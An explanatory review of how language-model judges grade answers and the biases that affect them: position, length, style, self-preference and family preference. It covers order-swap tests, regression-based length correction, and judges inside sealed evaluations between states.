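# Self-preference and model-family bias in language model judges

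## How model judges grade and where bias can enter

A judge is a language model that grades answers from candidate models. Developers and researchers use judges to rank models, select preferred answers for training new models, and guide decisions during development (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026, *Who Judges Matters*). The judge may itself be a candidate or be closely related to one. If it rates its own or a related model's answers higher than they deserve, the ranking depends partly on which model is the judge.

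Some tasks don't need a judge, because a program can check a sum or run code against tests. Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way. Two good travel essays may not share a sentence, so older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, are of little use. Human graders can do the work, but they are slow and cost money. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports paying human graders about $35 an hour, and recommends model judges because they can grade at scale and give a written explanation with each verdict.

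Evaluators turn to a model judge because they lack a known correct verdict, as Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This also makes the judge hard to test. Checking whether it is right requires a reference verdict from a program, on tasks where one exists, or from human graders or a panel of other models.

### Three grading formats

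*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists rankings and written critiques among the many forms a judgment can take. Three formats matter most for studying self-preference, and one invented question can illustrate all three.

Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen. Answer A, the better one, says in two sentences that yeast gives off gas more slowly in the cold, so the baker should wait longer or move the dough somewhere warmer. Answer B is four times as long. It compliments the user on the question, makes the same two points in a numbered list, and adds the false claim that a night in a cold kitchen kills the yeast.

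In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question with both answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Here it should name A. Zheng and colleagues prompted the judge to weigh factors such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth, and to give an explanation before its verdict. Comparing every pair of n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so 10 candidates need 45 and 20 need 190.

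In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. Each answer needs to be graded only once, but the scores can miss small differences between answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected scores to change more than pairwise verdicts when one judge replaces another. Researchers know less about the biases of direct scoring because most earlier work studied the choice between two answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) aims to narrow that gap.

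In rubric grading, the judge decides whether an answer meets or fails each criterion on a list, instead of grading it on overall impression. For the dough question, the criteria might be that the answer explains that cold slows the yeast, tells the baker what to do, and makes no false claim about yeast. Answer A meets all three, and answer B fails the last. A judge that marks B as meeting the last criterion has made a false pass. The false-pass rate is the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly marks as passed. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 cases. Some of the criteria are negative, so an answer loses points by meeting them.

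In rubric grading, the judge grades a single answer against stated criteria, so answer order cannot bias the grade and the judge does not have to decide what a 7 means. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that the change of format also matters for length bias and self-preference. That is plausible, but a judge can still read a criterion generously for one author and strictly for another.

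### Bias, noise and leniency

A judge's error is its score for an answer minus the reference score, and it can take three forms. Random error scatters around zero, so its average shrinks as the number of questions grows. General leniency raises every candidate's score by about the same amount, which leaves their order roughly unchanged. Bias is a systematic departure from the reference verdict that depends on something other than quality, such as the answer's position or which model wrote it. Adding more questions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

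*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, had a judge and several blind human reviewers grade the same solutions. On average, the judge's grades were within 0.01 points of the reviewers' mean, while the highest and lowest human grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart. The judge was therefore neither lenient nor harsh overall, but it could still have marked one group of answers up and another down. It also tracked the human grades less closely on model-written solutions. For the correctness of the legal result, the correlation was 0.62 on those solutions and 0.76 on human-written ones. This difference is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't establish bias because a weaker correlation doesn't show whether the judge graded too high or too low.

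A judge may rank answers in nearly the same order as human graders and still score all of them too low, as some model graders do with student essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore reports the constant offset from human scores separately from agreement.

Pombal and colleagues separate leniency from self-preference with a ratio. They measure how often a judge rules more favourably than the reference warrants, then divide the rate for its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria regardless of which model wrote the answer is lenient, but its ratio is 1. If it wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria in its own answers and 20% in unrelated models' answers, its ratio is 1.5, and leniency alone doesn't explain the difference.

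Six biases recur in the chapters that follow:

- Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it stands in the prompt.
- Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a tendency to rate a longer answer higher when the extra words add nothing.
- Style bias is the same tendency towards features of presentation, such as the numbered list and the friendly opening of answer B.
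- Self-preference, or self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models.
- Family preference is a judge's extra support, beyond what quality earns, for candidates of its own model family, meaning models from one developer that share a line of training, such as the Qwen or Llama models.
- Own-country preference is a judge's extra support for candidates from other developers in the country where its own developer built it.

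The last three are easy to confuse, so a study must be designed to separate them. For example, Awuni and colleagues measured family preference in a panel where no judge graded its own answers.

### The study that made the biases known

Zheng and colleagues brought three of these biases to wide notice in 2023. They used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Claude-v1 from Anthropic as judges. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the figures can't be applied to current judges.

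Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model judge could replace human graders. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and collected answers from six models. Model judges and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, with the humans casting about 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and pick the better answer.

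Model judges became popular because GPT-4 agreed with human graders on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. These percentages exclude ties, and a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie, so the judge's least stable verdicts were left out. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, where guessing would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two candidates, from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. High overall agreement can therefore hide bias in comparisons between similarly strong models, where the ranking depends on the judge.

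| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first position | Preferred the padded answer | Own win rate, compared with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% | 10% higher |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% | no self-favouring |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% | 25% higher |

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and showing each pair of answers to the judges in both orders. The test was hard because the answers were very similar, and even people could not always tell them apart. When the answers came from different models, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of cases for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1. Verdicts were also more stable on mathematics questions (86%) than on writing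 questions (42%).

Telling the judge to disregard the order of the answers did little to reduce position bias. GPT-4's consistency was 65.0% with the standard prompt, which included that instruction, and 62.5% with a shorter prompt that omitted both the instruction and the request for an explanation. Part of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a bias toward the label "Assistant A", since renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%. The study's remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and award a win only to an answer that won twice. Awuni and colleagues also found order effects in a panel of later open-weight judges, where 55.4% of verdicts reversed.

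"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for length bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding any information, and the reworded copy was placed in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on 2. The same judges always called a tie between two identical answers, so they were not choosing at random. However, the sample is small, and repetition is a crude way to lengthen an answer, so the test doesn't show how judges treat answers that are longer because they include mildly useful detail.

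A further experiment showed that GPT-4 can also misgrade answers for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. It graded wrong answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. The text in the prompt had misled it. When GPT-4 solved each problem beforehand and the grading prompt included that solution, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

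Zheng and colleagues had less evidence on self-preference than on the other biases they studied. They compared how often each model won under each judge with how often it won under human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. With limited data and small differences, Zheng and colleagues concluded that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". They noted that a better experiment would be difficult because one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Separating favouritism from real differences in quality therefore required other methods. Later papers often cite the study as having shown self-enhancement bias, though it did not claim to.

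### When nobody may read the answers

In all of these experiments, someone could read what the judge had read, but two rival states comparing their models may not allow that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how states could evaluate each other's models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from each of them. For work too sensitive for foreign inspectors, they suggest a jointly built "evaluations bot", an AI system that would handle the secret material and release only a harmless final result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise proposes hardware that would show each party only the outcome of an evaluation. If the judge inside such a system favored its own family or country, the losing side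 would see a lower score but could not reread the answers. The hardware could prove which judge had run, but not that the judge was fair. The same limit applies to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which would let auditors confirm the declared configuration of a sealed grader. Practice has not yet gone this far. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report a pilot that hid Google's model weights from an outside evaluator and the evaluator's prompts from Google, but the evaluator's staff still decrypted and graded the outputs. Between governments, the United States and China have agreed to talks and a channel for AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), another sealed design, guards against a biased judge by drawing its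 monitoring model from a different vendor and family than the three models it supervises. That may not be enough for two rival states, because the monitoring model could still come from one of them.

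## Checking whether answer order changes the verdict

Position bias is the easiest of the six biases to measure because the test needs no reference verdict. Swapping two answers in the prompt does not change their quality, so an unbiased judge should name the same winner in both orders. The results are counts, so they could be released from a sealed evaluation between two states without revealing any answer.

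### The order-swap test

1. Show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, with the same prompt and settings.
2. Count how often the first place wins. Each answer stands first once and second once, so a judge with no position bias chooses the first place in half of its decisions, leaving ties aside.
3. Count how often the winning answer changes when the order changes. This share of pairs is the reversal rate.
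4. Repeat a sample of prompts without changing the order, to see how often the verdict changes anyway.
5. Combine the two verdicts on each pair, usually by averaging them with a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

The test needs to count both how often the verdict changes when the answers are swapped and how often the judge picks the answer shown first. If a judge picks the answer shown first both times in half of the pairs where its verdict changes, and the answer shown second both times in the other half, it picks the answer shown first exactly 50% of the time overall, even if its verdict changes often.

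The repeats in step 4 separate the effect of order from ordinary instability. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open-weight judges with deterministic settings. Repeating 100 prompts changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Judges that run on a company's servers can be less stable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two such judges changed verdicts on identical prompts, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which studies judges of edited images, Qwen3.5 changed 10.5% of its verdicts on a plain repeat and 60.9% after a swap, so order explains most of those changes.

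A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still biased, for example if it always chooses the first answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that Qwen 3 8B had nearly perfect repeatability (0.992 out of 1) but the largest position bias of the 21 judges they tested. They recommend at least three repeats with caching turned off, because cached responses would make any judge look stable.

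### Why random error cannot reverse more than half the pairs

Suppose a judge really does prefer one of two answers but makes random errors. In each order it names the preferred answer with probability p, and the two verdicts are independent. The winner changes if the judge is right the first time and wrong the second, which has probability p(1 − p), or wrong and then right, which has the same probability. The reversal rate is therefore

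R = 2p(1 − p) = 0.5 − 2(p − 0.5)².

The squared term is never negative, so R cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when the judge chooses at random (p = 0.5). A judge with p = 0.9 reverses 18% of pairs. R can vary with the difficulty of the pair, but its average across pairs still cannot exceed 0.5. A true reversal rate above 50% therefore means that the order affects the verdict.

The limit applies to the true rate, and a small sample can exceed it by chance. A judge with a true rate of 50% will reverse 29 or more of 50 pairs about one time in six. The limit also covers only changes from one winner to the other. If changes to or from a tie also count, random error can change up to two thirds of verdicts, a maximum reached when all three verdicts are equally likely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts from Llama 3 8B on 76.2% of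 1,120 pairs, which is above the two-thirds limit too.

Now take a judge that ignores content and chooses the first place with probability q. The winner changes whenever the judge chooses the same place twice, so

R = q² + (1 − q)² = 0.5 + 2(q − 0.5)².

This rate is never below 0.5. Awuni and colleagues used the two formulas to interpret 9,312 judgments from four judge families, each of which compared six pairs of answers per prompt, in both orders, on 194 prompts. The judges chose the answer shown first 77.8% of the time and reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. A judge that ignored content and chose the first answer at that rate would reverse its verdicts on about 65% of pairs (0.778² + 0.222²), so content still had some influence.

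The two counts also imply that in nearly every reversed pair, the judge chose the answer shown first both times. Random error would have led it to choose the answer shown second both times about as often. Without ties, the share of pairs in which the first position won twice, minus the share in which the second position won twice, must equal 2 × 0.778 − 1, or 55.6%. That is almost exactly the reversal rate, and ties probably account for the small difference.

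When the answer order was swapped, Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. If Gemma's choices did not depend on content, its rate would mean it chose the first answer about 88% of the time. The evidence of position bias is weaker for Yi, which is only 3.4 points above the 50% limit, with a typical sampling error of about 1.5 points for the 1,164 pairs each judge saw. Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so their reversal rates alone cannot distinguish random error from mild position bias.

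Gemma, used alone as the judge, disagreed with a balanced panel of all four families on 58.3% of comparisons. Someone who had seen only one answer order might easily have attributed this disagreement to family preference rather than to Gemma's instability.

### What combining the two orders repairs and loses

If a judge picks an answer because of its position, judging the pair in both orders gives each answer one win, and the average is a tie. Neither answer then gains from its position. But averaging also discards any slight preference the judge had between the two answers, because a preference that position overrode produces the same tie as no preference.

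Averaging the verdicts from both orders can make unequal candidates look much closer than they are. If a judge reverses 78.8% of the comparisons between two candidates, each candidate gets half a point for each of those pairs. Even if the better candidate wins every remaining pair, it scores only 0.212 + 0.394, or about 61%. Averaging can hide other biases in the same way. The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured was about three times as large on pairs with stable verdicts, although those pairs are a selected group, with far more from Qwen than from Gemma.

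Evaluators also disagree about how to score a pair when one order gives a win and the other a tie. Zheng and colleagues count the pair as a tie, Pombal and colleagues count it as a win, and Awuni and colleagues average the two orders, which gives the winner three quarters of a point. The same verdicts can therefore produce different win rates, so evaluators need to say which rule they used.

Averaging numerical scores across both orders can still produce a winner when the verdict flips. Suppose the judge scores answer A 9 and answer B 6 when A comes first, then A 7 and B 8 when B comes first. The winner changes, but A still wins on average, 8 to 7. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested this method against human verdicts on 80 questions. With GPT-4 as judge, three scores in each order gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for six scores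 without balanced orders. The gain for ChatGPT was larger, from 55.6% to 58.7%. Both gains are small for a sample of 80 questions, though neither required more scores.

A verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped can still be wrong. Shaik and colleagues tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. When swapping the answers changed a judge's verdict, one of its two verdicts had to be wrong, but even the stable verdicts were right only 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

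Running both orders doubles the number of judgments. Showing each pair once in random order avoids this and removes the expected advantage either candidate gets from its position, but gives no reversal rate. An evaluator can estimate that rate by swapping the order for a sample of pairs. Shaik and colleagues tried predicting reversals from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Their predictor ranked a reversing pair above a stable one 62% to 85% of the time on JudgeBench. It needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot work with a closed judge.

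### How much order matters to different judges

Wang and colleagues showed how much answer order alone can change a result by having ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, an open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. Testing only the first order would have suggested extreme self-preference, and testing only the second would have suggested the reverse. GPT-4, used as the judge, favoured the first position instead, with Vicuna winning 51.3% of comparisons when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second. The prompt had told both judges not to let the order affect them.

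As in Zheng and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed the verdict most often in close comparisons. GPT-4's verdict changed on 37 of the 80 questions for Vicuna against ChatGPT, but on only 4 for Vicuna against the weaker Alpaca-13B. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with 15 judges in *Judging the Judges*, and found that prompt length had little effect. However, they estimated the quality gap from the same verdicts and counted a reversed pair as half a win, so frequent reversals automatically shrink the measured gap. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about close comparisons than the Alpaca test.

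Shi and colleagues also found that a judge's position bias can change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position bias on MT-Bench but favoured the answer shown second on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. When the answers were swapped, Claude 3 Haiku kept the same winner in 57% of pairs on MT-Bench and 23% on DevBench.

Norman and colleagues tested newer models in March and April 2026. The median reversal rate across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. They also measured position bias for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, as how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%.

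| Judge | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

The best of these judges have much less position bias than the judges of 2023, but knowing who developed a judge is a poor way to predict its position bias. Google's models appear at both ends of the table, as do both Chinese and American models.

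A low figure on one task does not carry over to another either. Norman and colleagues measured Claude Haiku 4.5 at only 4.1 points from 50% on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 908 cases in which its verdict depended on order. The model chose the candidate shown second both times in 794 of them and the candidate shown first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for one position. Evaluators should therefore run the swap test on the questions and candidates they intend to use.

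Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably remove order effects. In Shi and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, kept the same winner when the order changed in 76% of MT-Bench pairs and 84% of DevBench pairs, compared with 76% and 80% for GPT-4o. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) used DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, and reports agreement of 0.70 to 0.80 between its rankings in different orders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For judges that write out ordinary reasoning, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that omitting the reasoning reduced the most extreme order effects in pairwise comparison, but intermediate reasoning gave the least position bias when the judge ranked a whole list. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so their figures do not show whether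 reasoning removes order effects in newer systems.

### When one side always stands in the same place

Position bias distorts scores most when a candidate's answers always appear in the same position. Suppose two states' models write equally good answers, and one state's answer always comes first. A judge that picks the first answer in 77.8% of such pairs would give that state 77.8% of the wins, and nobody could tell from the final score that position was the cause. Both states could guard against this by approving code that shows the judge every pair in both orders and releases, along with the score, how often the judge picked the first answer and how often its verdict changed when the order was swapped.

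An imbalance can also arise by accident. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Claude-v1's answers appeared second far more often than first in the MT-Bench data, while LLaMA-13B's mostly appeared first. The judges favoured the second answer overall, so this imbalance shifted the models' estimated abilities. Collecting more comparisons with the same imbalance would not have corrected this. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges, stores the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score unless the evaluator shuffled the answers, as Norman and colleagues did.

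Showing more answers at once does not help. When Shi and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of three, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% to 68% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 70% to 34%.

Direct scoring and rubric grading avoid answer-order bias if the judge sees one answer at a time, but the order of other items in the prompt can still affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose a score from a list of described options, and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. With five options, an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. The bias remained with only two options, the case closest to marking a criterion as met or failed. When a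 prompt listed several criteria together, their order also changed the scores.

This bias doesn't give either side a fixed advantage, since the judge uses the same list for every answer, but it can still change which answer wins when the scores are close. Changing the order of the options changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders was enough for most judges. Where averaging over ten orders brought scores closer to human ratings, averaging over three gave about two thirds of the improvement.

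## Checking whether length and style change the verdict

Unlike answer order, length and style are part of the answer, so changing them can also change its quality. An evaluator can rewrite an answer to change only its length or presentation, then check whether the verdict changes. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the answers unchanged, fit a regression that includes length, and see how much of the difference between two candidates remains.

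### Rewriting an answer without changing its content

The better answer to the bread question explains in two sentences that yeast works slowly in the cold. An evaluator could add a sentence that repeats the point, format the answer as a list under a heading, or open it with "There is no doubt that". The baker learns nothing more from any of these versions, so the grade should stay the same.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of test with a framework called CALM, which covers 12 biases. For the length test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a good answer and a weaker one to each of 500 mathematics and science questions, then lengthened the weaker one while keeping its content. Six judges compared each pair before and after the change. The robustness rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same. Ye and colleagues also repeated the unaltered comparisons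 to see how many verdicts would change anyway. For the tone test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Weaker answer lengthened | Better answer made cheerful | Better answer made sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8% | 90.0% | 80.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0% | 91.5% | 68.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 97.7% | 72.7% | 34.3% |
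| GLM-4 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 77.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9% | 95.2% | 60.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.4% | 88.4% | 72.6% | 30.7% |

Lengthening the weaker answer changed the verdict 2 to 11 percentage points more often than repeating the comparison unchanged. The effect is modest, but the answers differed in quality, and padding would probably change more verdicts between closely matched answers. The test also can't detect a bias against long answers, because only the weaker answer was lengthened and a judge with that bias would have kept its verdict.

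Tone mattered much more. Five of the six judges kept their verdict on about a third of pairs or fewer when the better answer sounded sad, but all six kept it on more than 90% when the weaker answer did, so they were marking the sad version down. Whether they were wrong to do so is less clear, because a human teacher might also mark down some of these answers. In one example from Ye and colleagues, an answer comparing two decimals adds that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality".

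A rewriting test needs evidence that the rewrite did not change the answer's quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) alters each answer in both directions for each of seven biases, making it both longer and shorter for example, so it would also detect a judge that penalizes length. Human graders checked the versions that a model had rewritten for length, tone or appeals to authority, and found no measurable change in quality.

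CALM does not test the effect of lists, headings or other formatting. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a formatting test with 500 mathematics problems, each with a correct answer in plain text and a wrong answer with typeset equations, step headings and labels. Preferring the wrong answer is an error whatever the judge's taste in formatting, but the judge may have made it by missing the mistake in the reasoning. An evaluator should run the same pairs without the formatting to find out how many errors the formatting caused.

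### When the longer answer is better

A longer answer often contains more of what the reader needs, so a judge that tends to choose longer answers isn't necessarily biased. If human graders choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the judge chooses it in 62%, the judge's excess preference for length is 2 percentage points, rather than the 12 that a comparison with 50% would suggest.

One way to test for length bias is to look only at pairs of answers that people rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) does this for judges of spoken answers, and every judge it tested preferred the longer answer in these pairs. This did not distort the ranking of the candidates, because tied pairs made up only about 20% of the data and the preference for length did not favor any particular candidate. Length bias distorts a ranking when some candidates consistently give longer answers than others.

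Another way is to include human scores in the regression alongside length. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that length no longer had an effect when they did this. Without human scores, the regression cannot separate a judge's preference for length from a preference for the useful detail in longer answers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known regression correction. AlpacaEval was a popular leaderboard that compared each candidate's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The leaderboard's developers had randomised answer order but did not correct for length, because human graders showed a similar preference for longer answers. This became a problem once model builders began competing for rank. Asking the baseline model for as much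 detail as possible raised its win rate from 50.0% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

The correction starts with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. For candidate m and baseline b on one instruction x, it predicts

log-odds that m wins = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ.

The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second term, d is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this candidate. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length has less effect. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline.

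To compute the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long. They keep the other two terms, convert the log-odds to a probability for each of the 805 instructions, and average the results.

In an invented example with one instruction, the model term is −0.2, so the candidate is slightly weaker than the baseline, and the instruction term is 0. The candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the length coefficient φ is 0.8. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, length adds 0.61 to the log-odds, which brings the total to 0.41 and the chance of winning to 60%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the candidate was ahead only because its answer was longer. If its answer had been two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected chance would have been 64%, only 4 points higher.

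On the real leaderboard, the gap between the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 41 points to about 10 (41.9% for the concise version and 51.6% for the detailed one). An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Some open models with long answers fell.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards. This suggests that the correction removed more bias than useful signal. The evidence is not conclusive, because with so few models the improvement could have arisen by chance (Dubois and colleagues put the p-value at 0.07), and Arena voters may themselves favor long answers.

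Setting the length term to zero removes all of the advantage associated with length, including any that came from useful detail, so a candidate may lose credit for answers that are longer because they are more informative. The length coefficient is estimated from the candidate's own answers, so it can also reflect differences between instructions, such as the candidate writing more on subjects where it performs well.

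A developer could exploit the length correction by cutting the candidate's bad answers to a few characters. The candidate's losses then correlate with short answers, so the regression predicts that it would have done well with longer ones. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, a raw win rate of 3.7% became a corrected rate of 25.9%. They added a penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% but did not fully prevent the exploit.

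### Are newer judges less affected?

Two studies of more recent judges appear to disagree. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of MT-Bench answers. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. They conclude that length matters much less than it did in 2023, at least with the single pairwise prompt they used.

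Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, used controlled pairs instead. For each of 50 questions, a model expanded a short answer without adding facts. It also wrote the same content in both plain prose and markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges saw each markdown pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer. Norman and colleagues also tested Soumik's five judges, so the two studies' results can be compared.

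| Judge | Markdown over prose (Soumik) | Longer over shorter (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for length in one study and almost none in the other, but the studies measure different things. MT-Bench pairs come from different models and often differ in quality, so length is less likely to decide the result. Soumik's pairs have nearly the same content, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. A near-zero correlation is also hard to interpret without the same figure for human graders. If people preferred the longer answers in that set because they were better, a judge whose verdicts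 didn't correlate with length would be undervaluing those answers.

Soumik's length scores are rough. With 50 pairs, the typical sampling error is up to 0.14, so the scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are compatible with no preference. In 16 pairs the expansion was shorter than the original, so the score doesn't measure only a preference for padding. The score also depends on the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Evaluators should therefore test a judge with the exact prompt they will use.

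All five judges could tell when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. This check is good to run alongside a padding test, because a judge that ignored length could pass the padding test and still fail to notice missing content.

The formatting evidence points to a larger problem. On 30 of the markdown pairs, two human readers chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, and one of the two readers was Soumik. The readers agreed on only 53% of pairs, which suggests that people had no clear preference between the versions.

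The preference for markdown varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics questions and showed no preference on creative writing. Headings and lists may help a reader follow a calculation, so some of the preference on technical questions could be legitimate.

Length bias has probably weakened since 2023, when two of the three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested chose a padded answer 91% of the time. But no one has run the same test on old and new judges, and the low correlations from 2026 don't rule out a preference for length in close comparisons. Formatting bias shows no sign of a similar improvement. Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025, so their results can't show whether later models have the same preference.

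### How a preference for style becomes favouritism

A judge can favour a model's answers without recognising which model wrote them. Models pick up habits of layout and tone from the examples and human ratings used to train them, and related models are likely to share some of those habits. If the judge gives higher grades to answers written in its own style, it will favour related models.

A judge's preference for markdown can have a large effect on a comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means that, leaving ties aside, it would choose the markdown version in 88% of pairs with equal content. Suppose two candidates give equally good answers, but one uses markdown 90% of the time and the other 30%. If their choices of format are independent and the judge has no preference when the formats match, the first candidate will win about 73% of comparisons. If that candidate also comes from the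 judge's family, the result will look like family bias, even though a candidate from another family with the same formatting habits would win just as often.

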